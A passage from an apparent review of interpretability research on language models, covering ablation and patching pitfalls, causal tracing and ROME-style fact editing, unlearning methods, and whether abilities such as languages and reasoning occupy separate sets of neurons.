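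Even this test has limits. In many runs, a probe could still recover some of the information after 100 deletions, the maximum allowed. A network might also store the information in a form that no linear probe can read. In one run, the probe could no longer read it after 23 deletions, but the model still solved the task perfectly well.

### Patching and joint removal can mislead too

Redundancy is also a problem for activation patching, which can err in the opposite direction. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) gives a construction with two components. A network adds their contributions and answers "yes" if the sum is positive and "no" if it is negative. On one input, each contributes −½, so the sum is −1. On a matched input, each contributes +1.

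Patching one component from the second input into the first changes the sum to ½, and the answer becomes "yes". Removing (ablating) one component instead changes the sum to −½, and the answer stays "no". Each component therefore looks decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation. This happens because patching measures the difference between a component's contributions on the two inputs, here 1½, while ablation measures the size of its contribution on one of them, here ½.

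Khemais observed the same disagreement in small transformers trained to look up a value by its key. A marker in the prompt indicated whether the key was written plainly or in a fixed code that the model had to reverse. In one network, patching the output of the first MLP changed the answer in 85 per cent of tests. But when Khemais ablated the weights that produced that output, the network still answered 57 per cent of prompts of the affected kind correctly.

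The result of joint ablation can be hard to predict, even though it seems the natural remedy. In another of these networks, removing one direction from an attention head made the network decode keys that were not in code, so it gave the corresponding wrong answer on 93 per cent of plain prompts. It still answered 96 per cent of coded prompts correctly. When Khemais also removed directions from the MLP in the same layer, the network answered almost all plain prompts correctly but made the opposite error, reading 98 per cent of coded keys literally.

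Removing an attention head changes the input to the MLPs after it, so their outputs change too. Across 39 ablations in five networks, predictions that ignored such interactions were less accurate where the interactions were larger (rank correlation −0.83). An engineer therefore cannot work out the effect of removing several components by adding up the effects of removing each one alone.

### What an ablation can establish

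A large effect from a single ablation shows that the network, altered in that particular way, could not compensate for the loss of the component on the inputs tested. Removing the super weight in Llama-7B has such an effect, though it is a single weight rather than a module. An ablation that forces an activation far outside its natural range may do damage that has little to do with the component's normal function. A small effect shows only that the remaining components can produce much the same output.

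Some of these ambiguities are easy to reduce. Rushing and Nanda recommend either not replacing a component's output with zero, which changes the size of the residual stream the most, or holding the rescaling fixed during the ablation. Comparing the direct and total effects shows whether later components have compensated. Testing a few intermediate strengths of the intervention shows whether the response is gradual and whether the intervention stays within the range of values that real inputs produce. The effect of removing a whole subspace needs to be compared with the effect of removing random subspaces of the same size.

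Joint ablation is the most direct test for redundancy, but testing the many possible combinations takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues tested their account of GPT-2 Small by removing the same heads from the complete model and from a reduced one containing only the 26 heads in their explanation. If the explanation is complete, the two should respond alike. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups such as the name movers. But as with adversarial images, a deliberate search found a failure that random tests had missed. When the search chose heads to remove one at a time, making the responses differ as much as possible, the discrepancy reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original gap of 3.56 between the names' logits.

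Their explanation did predict a new kind of mistake. If the model relies on detecting which name occurs twice, an extra mention of Mary should cause errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, up from less than 1 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent. The researchers concede that someone could have found these sentences without studying any heads, and that they do not fully understand how the heads behave on them.

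## Where a fact is stored and where it can be edited

Successfully editing a fact in a language model is weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited weights. To correct one false answer without retraining the model, an engineer can try to find the weights that store the fact and change them. An editing method called ROME takes this approach, and the edited model usually gives the new answer. But later experiments showed that edits also work in places where the model does not seem to store the fact.

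### Tracing the Space Needle to a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME together with causal tracing, the form of activation patching they used to decide where to edit. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record its activations.
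2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one clean hidden state, which is the residual stream for one token after one layer. The later layers then compute as usual.

The effect of a hidden state is the amount of probability that comes back:

effect = *P*(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − *P*(Seattle, with noise)

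Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state after layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. States in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the model is about to produce the answer there.

The MLPs seemed to contribute most at the subject's last token. Restoring their outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When the researchers kept the MLP outputs at that token fixed at their corrupted values, restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helped. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up what the model has learned about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

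### Writing a new fact into the weights

ROME tests this conclusion by editing one MLP's down projection *W*, the same kind of matrix that contains the super weights. It treats *W* as a store of keys and values. The key *k* is the list of the MLP's internal activations at the subject's last token, and the value *v* = *Wk* is the MLP's output.

Suppose an engineer wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first computes the key *k*\* for "Space Needle", averaging over 50 random opening phrases so that the key does not depend on one context. It then searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it replaces *W* with

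*Ŵ* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia, records which key entries tend to be active together in ordinary text. *Λ* is a column of numbers proportional to the gap between the new value and the old one. The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column multiplied by a row. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*.

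The formula also gives the effect on any other key *k*. Its output moves in the same direction as the edited one, by this share of the full change:

share = (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k* / (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*

If *C* were the identity matrix and all keys had length 1, the share of the change that reached another key would be the cosine similarity of the two keys. A landmark whose key had a similarity of 0.3 to the Space Needle's would receive 30 per cent of the change. The factor *C*⁻¹ reduces this spillover by moving the edit away from directions that are common in ordinary text. A later method, MEMIT, spreads such updates over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

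Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert. After each edit, they checked whether the model preferred the new answer to the old one on the original prompt and on paraphrases. They also checked neighbouring subjects for which the old answer was still right, such as other places in Seattle. The table gives the success rates for GPT-2 XL. MEND, a competing method, uses a separately trained network to predict the weight changes.

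| Method | Original prompt (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. It worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, roughly where the tracing effects were strongest. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. But both patterns were averages over many facts, while an engineer correcting an error needs to know about the specific fact involved.

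### Tracing does not pick the best layer

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts from CounterFact that the model completed correctly. They traced each fact, then tried editing it at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and at eight other layers ranging from the first to the last. For many facts, the layer identified by tracing was outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit.

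Their main measure was the rewrite score, the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase:

rewrite score = (*p* after − *p* before) / (1 − *p* before)

Raising the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 gives a score of 0.5, because it is half of the largest possible increase. A paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts. A neighbourhood score measures how much the edit affects a similar subject, such as Marseille after an edit to Paris. It is 1 if the new answer's probability for that subject stays the same and 0 if it changes as much as possible.

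If tracing shows where to edit, a layer with a strong tracing effect for a fact should also give a high rewrite score for that fact. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could predict from the choice of layer alone, and how much more by adding the tracing effect.

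| Kind of edit and score | Method | Variation predicted from layer (%) | From layer and tracing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact, rewrite score | ROME | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Insert a false fact, paraphrase score | ROME | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| Erase a fact, rewrite score | ROME | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Fact Forcing, rewrite score | Fine-tuning five layers | 63.4 | 66.6 |

The choice of layer explains 94.7 per cent of the variation in the rewrite score, and tracing adds 0.1 percentage points. However, ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation must come from failures at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. The paraphrase score is a better test because layer leaves most of its variation unexplained, and even there tracing adds only 2.4 points.

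The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, the cases in which an engineer would most expect a precise location to help.

Hase and colleagues also changed the editing problem to make it more like tracing. Tracing helped a little in one variant, Fact Forcing, in which they added noise to the subject's name and trained the model to give the true answer anyway. With fine-tuning, tracing improved the prediction of editing success by about 3 points. Fact Forcing has almost no practical use, because nobody needs to correct a model's answers about noisy names. Even in this variant, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

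They suggest that edits succeed in unexpected layers because one layer can override others. If layers 5 to 9 together raise the score of "Seattle" by 6, an edit to layer 17 can still make the model answer "Paris" by raising the score of "Paris" by 10. They write that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Causal tracing may still be useful for choosing a single layer in which to edit all facts. It drew attention to MLPs and to the subject's last token, and its average results led researchers to layer 6, where ROME works well. Researchers have continued to use it this way. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) traced facts in a small two-layer model, found stronger effects in the first layer, and applied ROME, MEMIT and two newer methods to that layer.

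### Successful edits at random places

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores something by editing that place and showing that the model's behaviour changes as expected. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how strong this evidence is. They studied truthfulness instead of single facts, using Alpaca-7B (a fine-tuned Llama-7B) and 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

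They began by repeating an earlier experiment. They used probes to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed direction to the output of those heads made the model more truthful. The same procedure on 16 random heads worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect, so the probed heads initially seemed special.

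But the procedure computed the direction from the same activations used to choose the heads by probing, which could have favoured those heads. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each location. They trained a rank-one change on pairs of true and false answers, and allowed it to affect only the chosen heads. The edit worked about as well at the 16 probed heads as the same training applied to the attention heads in every layer. It often worked just as well at random sets of 16 heads.

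Training 16 heads might give enough room to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, training that head alone worked as well as training all the heads. None of the five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, about a fifth of the model's heads could each serve as the "location" of truthfulness.

The locations are still not all equivalent, since 19 of the 24 heads did worse. The probed heads also had a slight advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed answers instead of having the model write its own. Truthfulness is also a much broader behaviour than recalling where the Space Needle is, so more heads may be able to influence it. But the experiment does show that editing only the suspected location isn't enough to confirm it. Researchers also need to show that the edit works better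 there than an equally well-optimised edit does elsewhere.

### Two paths to Angela Merkel's mother tongue

A model may also have several ways of recalling the same fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for small sets of layers that are enough to recall a fact. They call such a set a minimal path if removing any of its layers would disrupt the recall.

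Their example is the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". They first look for the layer where the model has finished processing the name. To test a layer, they copy the name's activations from that layer into all later ones. If the model still answers "German", it needs no further processing of the name. In the example, the model reaches this point at layer 9.

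They then look for earlier layers that the model can skip. They run the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and put his activations into the skipped layers. When they pass Merkel's name directly into layer 5, the model answers "English", so they have skipped something it needs. When they pass the name into layer 4 instead, the model answers "German". They can then pass layer 4's output directly to layer 8. They continue the search this way, skipping as many layers as they can each time.

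To find a second path, they repeated the search without requiring it to finish by layer 9. For Merkel's mother tongue, this path was deeper and spread over more of the network. They applied both searches to 2,000 facts in each of two models.

| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average last layer of the first path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the first path, including the input | 5.91 | 7.97 |
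| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer of the second path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Average length of the second path, including the input | 9.47 | 10.47 |

Most facts therefore need several layers, and most have a second path. For about a third of the facts in each model, the researchers could also join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. "Non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen better than Llama, in which two-thirds of the first paths skip no layers.

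The last state on a path does not always contain all the information needed to recall the fact. When the researchers gave the later layers only that state and replaced everything before it with another subject's activations, recall failed for 44.5 per cent of first paths in Llama and 56.1 per cent in Qwen. Earlier layers on the path must therefore sometimes pass information directly to other tokens, which makes it harder to identify a single moment when the model retrieves a fact.

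Hochman and colleagues offer an explanation for the mismatch Hase and colleagues found. If recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, even if the weights at that step do not store the fact. They did not edit any weights, so this is a conjecture. The explanation also seems incomplete. ROME got high rewrite scores in GPT-J even at layer 25 of 28, whereas the first paths in the two newer models usually end well before the middle. An edit that late probably overrides the answer instead of changing a step in its recall, although GPT-J may process names differently.

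It is also unclear whether a model normally uses the second path. As with self-repair, this path may matter only when something disturbs the usual one. Its depth depends on the test. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with copies of Merkel's own activations instead of Gates's, the path's average last layer moved from 13.93 to 17.73 in Llama, but its average length hardly changed.

### Damage to related facts and earlier edits

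An edit can produce the desired answer and still leave the model inconsistent. ROME's edits work in only one direction. After an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the model may still complete "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" with the old answer, so an engineer has to make both edits. Two benchmarks, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, test whether a model also updates the consequences of an edit, and edits often fail these tests. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France.

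An edit can also change too much about its subject. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift, and give the example of a model that starts treating an island as a university campus after an edit to the island's location. Hase and colleagues estimated drift from how badly the edited model predicted descriptions written by the original model. Editing later layers generally caused less drift, while editing earlier ones tended to do better on the other measures, so the best layer to edit depends on which kind of damage an engineer most wants to avoid.

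Repeated edits can interfere with one another. If one edit gives key *k*₁ the value *v*₁, and a second edit to the same matrix uses key *k*₂, the first key's value becomes

*v*₁ + *Λ*₂(*C*⁻¹*k*₂)ᵀ*k*₁

Suppose each later edit moves the first value by 1 per cent of its size. After 1,000 edits, the value will have moved by about 32 per cent if the changes point in random directions, and by 1,000 per cent if they all point the same way. Researchers have found that models lose earlier edits and some general ability as edits accumulate.

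AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues published in 2025, reduces this interference by protecting a set of existing keys *K*₀. It multiplies the proposed change *Δ* by a matrix *P* chosen so that *PK*₀ = 0. The protected outputs then stay the same:

(*W* + *ΔP*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

This protection requires a large change to the weights when the new fact's key is close to a protected key. Suppose the protected keys all point along (1, 0) and the key to edit is (0.995, 0.1). The edit can use only the second entry, 0.1, so the weights have to change by ten times the desired change in the output. The output for any unprotected key with a large second entry will then also change a great deal.

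This may be why AlphaEdit did poorly in a test of unlearning, which means removing information from a model instead of replacing it. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (*LACUNA*, 2026) trained models to memorise the personal details of invented people, then tried to remove some of those details. AlphaEdit could not separate the details to forget from similar ones to keep, and stronger settings damaged both almost equally, though the models' general abilities stayed almost intact. SimNPO, which trains against the unwanted answers without first locating them, made the models forget much more but slightly reduced their general ability.

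Damage to closely related information may be worse in practice than these results suggest. Boglioni and colleagues always tested whether the methods could remove one type of detail, such as e-mail addresses, while keeping another, because some methods did badly when both were of the same type. Other editing methods leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC and GRACE, for example, keep corrections in a separate memory and consult it when a relevant prompt arrives. They can correct an answer without anyone knowing where the model stores the old one, but the old fact remains in the weights.

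### Editing the place where a model looks up a fact

Supporters of localisation can reply that causal tracing was the wrong method for choosing where to edit. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that methods based on a model's final output tend to select the components that extract and format an answer. Editing those components may suppress the answer in one format but leave the fact available in others. They propose editing the MLPs that look up the fact instead.

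They tested this on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 1,567 athletes from three sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to give some athletes the wrong sport. Their loss also penalised changes to other athletes' sports and to the prediction of ordinary text:

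*L* = *λ*₁ *L*_new fact + *λ*₂ *L*_other facts + *λ*₃ *L*_ordinary text

For comparison, they used the same procedure on the whole model, on components chosen by causal tracing, and on random components. All the partial edits had the same number of trainable weights.

When the researchers changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, models edited at the lookup layers chose the new sport in multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. On CounterFact, the lookup edits also carried over better to multiple-choice questions and had slightly fewer side effects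 on neighbouring facts.

This is better evidence than a successful edit alone, because the researchers compared the chosen location with random ones of the same size. It is also compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing cannot choose the best layer for each fact, because Guo and colleagues used other methods to choose one set of layers for a whole group of facts. In both experiments, the choice of layer can matter even though causal tracing is a poor way to choose the layer.

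Editing the lookup layers did not work better in every test. When Guo and colleagues changed every athlete in a sport to a golfer, most locations worked about equally well. On CounterFact, retraining brought back almost nothing whichever components they had edited, so that test could not show an advantage for the lookup layers. A fact might also survive an edit to the early layers through the second paths that Hochman and colleagues found, but nobody has tested whether this explains the 20 per cent that returned.

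Evidence from unlearning is also mixed. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used controlled experiments and rejected the assumption that finding and changing specific weights is an effective way to remove knowledge. Restricting the changes to weights known to hold the information did not always improve the balance between forgetting that information and keeping the rest.

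Boglioni and colleagues got a more favourable result by deciding in advance where their models would store each person's details. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. During training, a group's data could change only the weights assigned to that group, so the researchers could later check whether an unlearning method changed the right weights. They measured the probability that a random weight from the right set showed more sign of the method's intervention than a random weight from outside it. Chance would give 0.5.

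When removing e-mail addresses from the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515 for how well its changes targeted the weights that stored them, the best result among the existing methods. Another method, for which the researchers specified the weights to change, scored 0.915, but SimNPO made the model forget almost as well. A model can therefore stop giving an answer even when the changes are only slightly concentrated in the weights that store it.

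The difference appeared when the researchers tried to recover the e-mail addresses. They fine-tuned each model on other people's details, then questioned it up to 200 times about each person whose details were supposed to have been removed. Models edited with the method that targeted the right weights leaked the fewest addresses, but for phone and driver's licence numbers, models edited with SimNPO resisted the attack equally well.

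These results make it plausible that knowing where a fact is stored helps to erase it rather than just hide it. But the two methods also used different training objectives, which may explain part of the difference. The models also made localisation unusually easy, because the details to forget and the details to keep had separate weights from the start. In an ordinary model, the same weights may help to store both, so changing even the right weights could damage facts that an engineer wants to keep.

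## Do language models have separate parts for separate abilities?

In their unlearning experiment, Boglioni and colleagues reserved separate weights for each group of invented people before training began. Developers do not normally reserve weights for grammar, arithmetic or common sense, so if these abilities have separate parts in a language model, training must have separated them. Research from 2026 suggests that training does partly separate abilities. Languages and some broad kinds of reasoning depend on sets of neurons that researchers can disrupt with little effect on other abilities, while academic subjects such as biology show much less separation. However, these sets contain a thousand neurons or more, and knowing which set an ability depends on does little to explain a particular wrong answer.

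### Early definitions of a module

In 2020 Róbert Csordás and colleagues defined a module by what it can do. They froze a trained network's weights and learned a mask that either kept each weight or set it to zero. They trained the mask on one task, with a penalty for each weight it kept. The module was the small set of remaining weights, which could still do the task. The masks showed that a network that needed the same operation in two places tended to learn it twice instead of reusing weights, much as the trained skull network drew each half of the face separately.

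Daniel Filan and colleagues defined a module by its connections in 2021. They divided a network's neurons into groups and added up, over the groups, the share of connection weight that leads outside:

normalised cut = Σ (weight of connections leaving the group / weight of all connections of the group's neurons)

If each of two groups sends a tenth of its connection weight outside, the score is 0.2. Lower scores mean clearer groups, and trained networks often scored lower than copies with shuffled weights. But the score measures only wiring, and Béna and Goodman's pairs of subnetworks could have modular wiring without dividing the work.

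### Neurons for four kinds of task

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for functional modules in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They collected 46 tasks in four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain:

- language (8 tasks), such as choosing the right form of a verb
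- formal reasoning (20 tasks), including arithmetic, logic and computer code
- physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as judging whether an object will float
- social reasoning (9 tasks), such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition

Every problem has a partner that differs slightly and has a different right answer. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", for example, and "The key on the table" with "is". For each MLP neuron, the researchers calculated

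attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the partner) × ∂(lead)/∂(activation)

The lead is the score of the right answer to the original prompt minus the score of the right answer to its partner. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each unit of activation increases the lead of "are" over "is" by 0.2. Its attribution is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron has a high attribution only if its activation differs between the prompts and also influences the answer. This method, attribution patching, estimates for all neurons at once what activation patching would measure one neuron at a time. The estimate assumes that the lead changes linearly with each neuron's activation, and it can underrate a neuron that has a backup.

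Han and colleagues calculated the attributions at the last token before the answer, summed them over all the problems in a task, and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons. That gave each task a list of 1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of neurons on both by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

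If the lists are equally long, these figures mean that two tasks in the same domain share roughly 23 per cent of their important neurons, and two tasks in different domains share about 6 per cent. Lists drawn at random would share 0.1 per cent. Tasks in different domains therefore share many more important neurons than chance would produce, but even two tasks in the same domain do not share most of theirs.

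To test what the neurons do, the researchers took the list from one task and interfered with those neurons during another task.

| Domain of the neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in that domain (points) | Fall on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9 | 2.5 |

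Language and formal reasoning come close to a double dissociation, since disrupting the neurons for either one does little damage outside its own domain. The social result is not statistically significant. The overall figure of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the figure would be about 19 points.

The size of the effect also depends on the type of ablation. Han and colleagues replaced each activation with its value on the partner problem, which pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. When they instead used zeros or averages in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy within a domain fell by only 1.5 to 8.5 points. Accuracy still fell more within domains than across them, so the separation remains, but the model kept most of its accuracy without these neurons' normal activity.

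### Is it the wording or the reasoning?

Physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention people, so the neurons might reflect a task's vocabulary instead of the reasoning it requires. Han and colleagues checked this by repeating the overlap analysis on GPT-2 Small, which can process the same words but cannot solve most of the problems. It answered both versions correctly in 77 per cent of the language pairs, but in only 3 to 9 per cent of the pairs in the three reasoning domains. Guessing would give 25 per cent, and GPT-2 Small did worse than that on the reasoning pairs because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions.

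In GPT-2 Small, tasks overlapped 2.7 times as much within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the larger models. Without the language tasks, its ratio fell to 1.6. The small model therefore separates language from reasoning but hardly separates the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

This makes vocabulary an unlikely explanation by itself. But the researchers did not ablate any neurons in GPT-2 Small, and attribution probably has little to measure in a model that barely distinguishes two versions of a problem. They also grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the best of four similarity measures matched the four domains with a score of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for the neurons.

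Similar answers could also explain some of the grouping. Attribution at the last token favours neurons that help produce the answer, and tasks in the same domain often have similar answers, such as numbers in arithmetic. The similarity tests used only the prompts, so they don't rule this out. Some of the neurons may therefore help produce a kind of answer rather than carry out a kind of reasoning. Guo and colleagues raise a similar concern about using a model's final output to choose where to edit.

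### Languages separate more clearly than subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, reached a more negative result for academic subjects. They studied three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with 939,008 MLP neurons between them. One set of domains consisted of quantitative subjects, biomedical subjects, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The other consisted of English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For each neuron they calculated

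share for a domain = average activation in that domain / sum of the averages over all four domains

A neuron that is equally active in all four domains has a share of 0.25 in each. Armstrong and colleagues counted a neuron as strongly selective if one of its shares exceeded 0.60. They then zeroed the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest shares for one domain, measured the damage, and subtracted the damage caused by zeroing the same number of random neurons. They excluded the most active 0.1 per cent of neurons because removing those, like removing a super weight, harms every domain.

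They measured damage to subjects by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and damage to languages and code in nats. A rise of 1 nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Result | Academic subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly selective neurons | None | 0.65 to 1.14% |
| Average damage to the neurons' own domain | 12 to 18 points of accuracy | 1.82 to 3.37 nats |
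| Average damage to other domains | 3 to 8 points of accuracy | −0.06 to 0.01 nats |

The clearest case of a separate part for one ability is Chinese in Mistral-7B. Zeroing the neurons associated with Chinese raised the loss on Chinese text by 8.58 nats, which multiplies perplexity by more than 5,000. The same change raised perplexity on English text by about 1 per cent.

Zeroing a subject's neurons hurt that subject more than the others, although Armstrong and colleagues describe the damage as flat across subjects. They put the ratio of damage at no more than 2.4, but their averages imply at least 3.9 for one model. Zeroing the neurons for elementary science damaged every subject, probably because elementary science questions depend on general vocabulary and common sense. Subjects are therefore somewhat separate, but much less so than languages.

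A linear probe could still identify a question's subject with more than 85 per cent accuracy, because a probe can combine many weak signals even when no neuron is selective for a subject. Suppose each of 1,000 neurons is more active for biology than for physics by a tenth of its normal variation. No single neuron reliably distinguishes the two subjects, but if the neurons vary independently, the difference in their summed activity is 0.1 × √1,000, or about three, times the sum's normal variation.

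The sets for different languages overlapped by at most 0.3 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a neuron's shares add up to 1. A neuron with a share of 0.60 for Chinese can have at most 0.40 for Spanish, so it is unlikely to rank near the top for both. The sets for different subjects also barely overlapped, by at most 1.6 per cent, so only the damage distinguishes languages from subjects.

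### Why code neurons matter for mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues also gave the damaged models 150 school mathematics problems written in English. Zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons did. Zeroing the English neurons had little effect in two of the models. Han and colleagues similarly found that arithmetic and code share many neurons. The two teams used different models and chose their neurons in different ways, so the link between code and mathematics is probably real. If so, a set of neurons can be selective for one kind of text and still support an ability that seems unrelated.

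They explain the difference between languages and subjects by proposing that separate neurons develop only where the training data falls into groups with different tokens. Chinese text and computer code have their own characters and patterns, so training on them repeatedly adjusts weights that other text rarely uses. Questions about biology and physics are written in much the same English, so training on them adjusts many of the same weights.

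This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training models on different mixtures of data, and one of their results fits it poorly. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the mathematics score by 10 points in Llama-3.2-3B but by only 1.3 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers attribute the difference to how much Chinese mathematics each model saw in training, but Qwen was made by Alibaba, a Chinese company, so it presumably saw more.

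### Modules that cut across neurons

Armstrong and colleagues removed whole neurons, which leaves open whether a subject has a module made of directions instead. Saha and colleagues developed a way to look for such modules. They multiply a layer's activations by a matrix *Q* and divide the result into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. To remove a function, they set its block to zero and convert back with *Q*⁻¹. They allow three kinds of matrix:

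- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- A rotation mixes neurons but preserves all lengths and angles.
- A general invertible map can also stretch and skew the activations.

Suppose a network stores two quantities, *m* and *c*. If neuron 1's activation is *m* + *c* and neuron 2's is *m* − *c*, deleting either neuron damages both quantities, but a 45-degree rotation separates them. If neuron 1's activation is *m* + *c* and neuron 2's is *c*, no rotation can separate them, because the directions for *m* and *c* are not at right angles. A general linear map can still recover *m* by subtracting neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's.

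In a simple form, their dissociation index is

index = smaller of the two intended losses − larger of the two unintended losses

and it is zero if the result would be negative. One of their experiments used recurrent networks that see moving coloured dots and must report either the direction of motion or the colour, depending on a cue. With a general linear map, removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion from 87.2 to 50.8 per cent and accuracy on colour to 83.6. Removing the colour subspace lowered colour to 55.8 and motion to 84.6. The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the larger unintended loss is 3.6, so the index is about 0.28. That is a strong separation for a task with two possible answers, because guessing gives 50 per cent and no loss can be much larger than 37 points.

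In the eleven-task network, the index rose from 0.00 by neuron to 0.37 after rotation and 0.47 after a general linear map. The researchers compared a task that requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with one that requires reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Both tasks are simple, and the network has only 256 neurons.

A map flexible enough to find a module might also create one that was not there, so Saha and colleagues tested for this in several ways. Two tasks that share most of their computation never scored above 0.06, even with the most favourable settings. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The learned maps therefore seem to find separation that already exists.

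These networks also show that being able to read information from a network is different from finding what the network uses. The researchers could predict the strength of the motion signal fairly well from one direction, and the strength of the colour signal from another. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a point. They had to remove a subspace of about 15 directions to get the full effect.

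The evidence from language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues trained maps to separate syntax from meaning in three models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in each subspace had the same grammatical structure or the same meaning. In GPT-2 XL, syntax and meaning did not separate into different sets of neurons on the strictest version of this test. But after a general linear map, the sentence with matching syntax appeared among the nearest neighbours in the semantic subspace only about 5 per cent as often as in the syntactic subspace.

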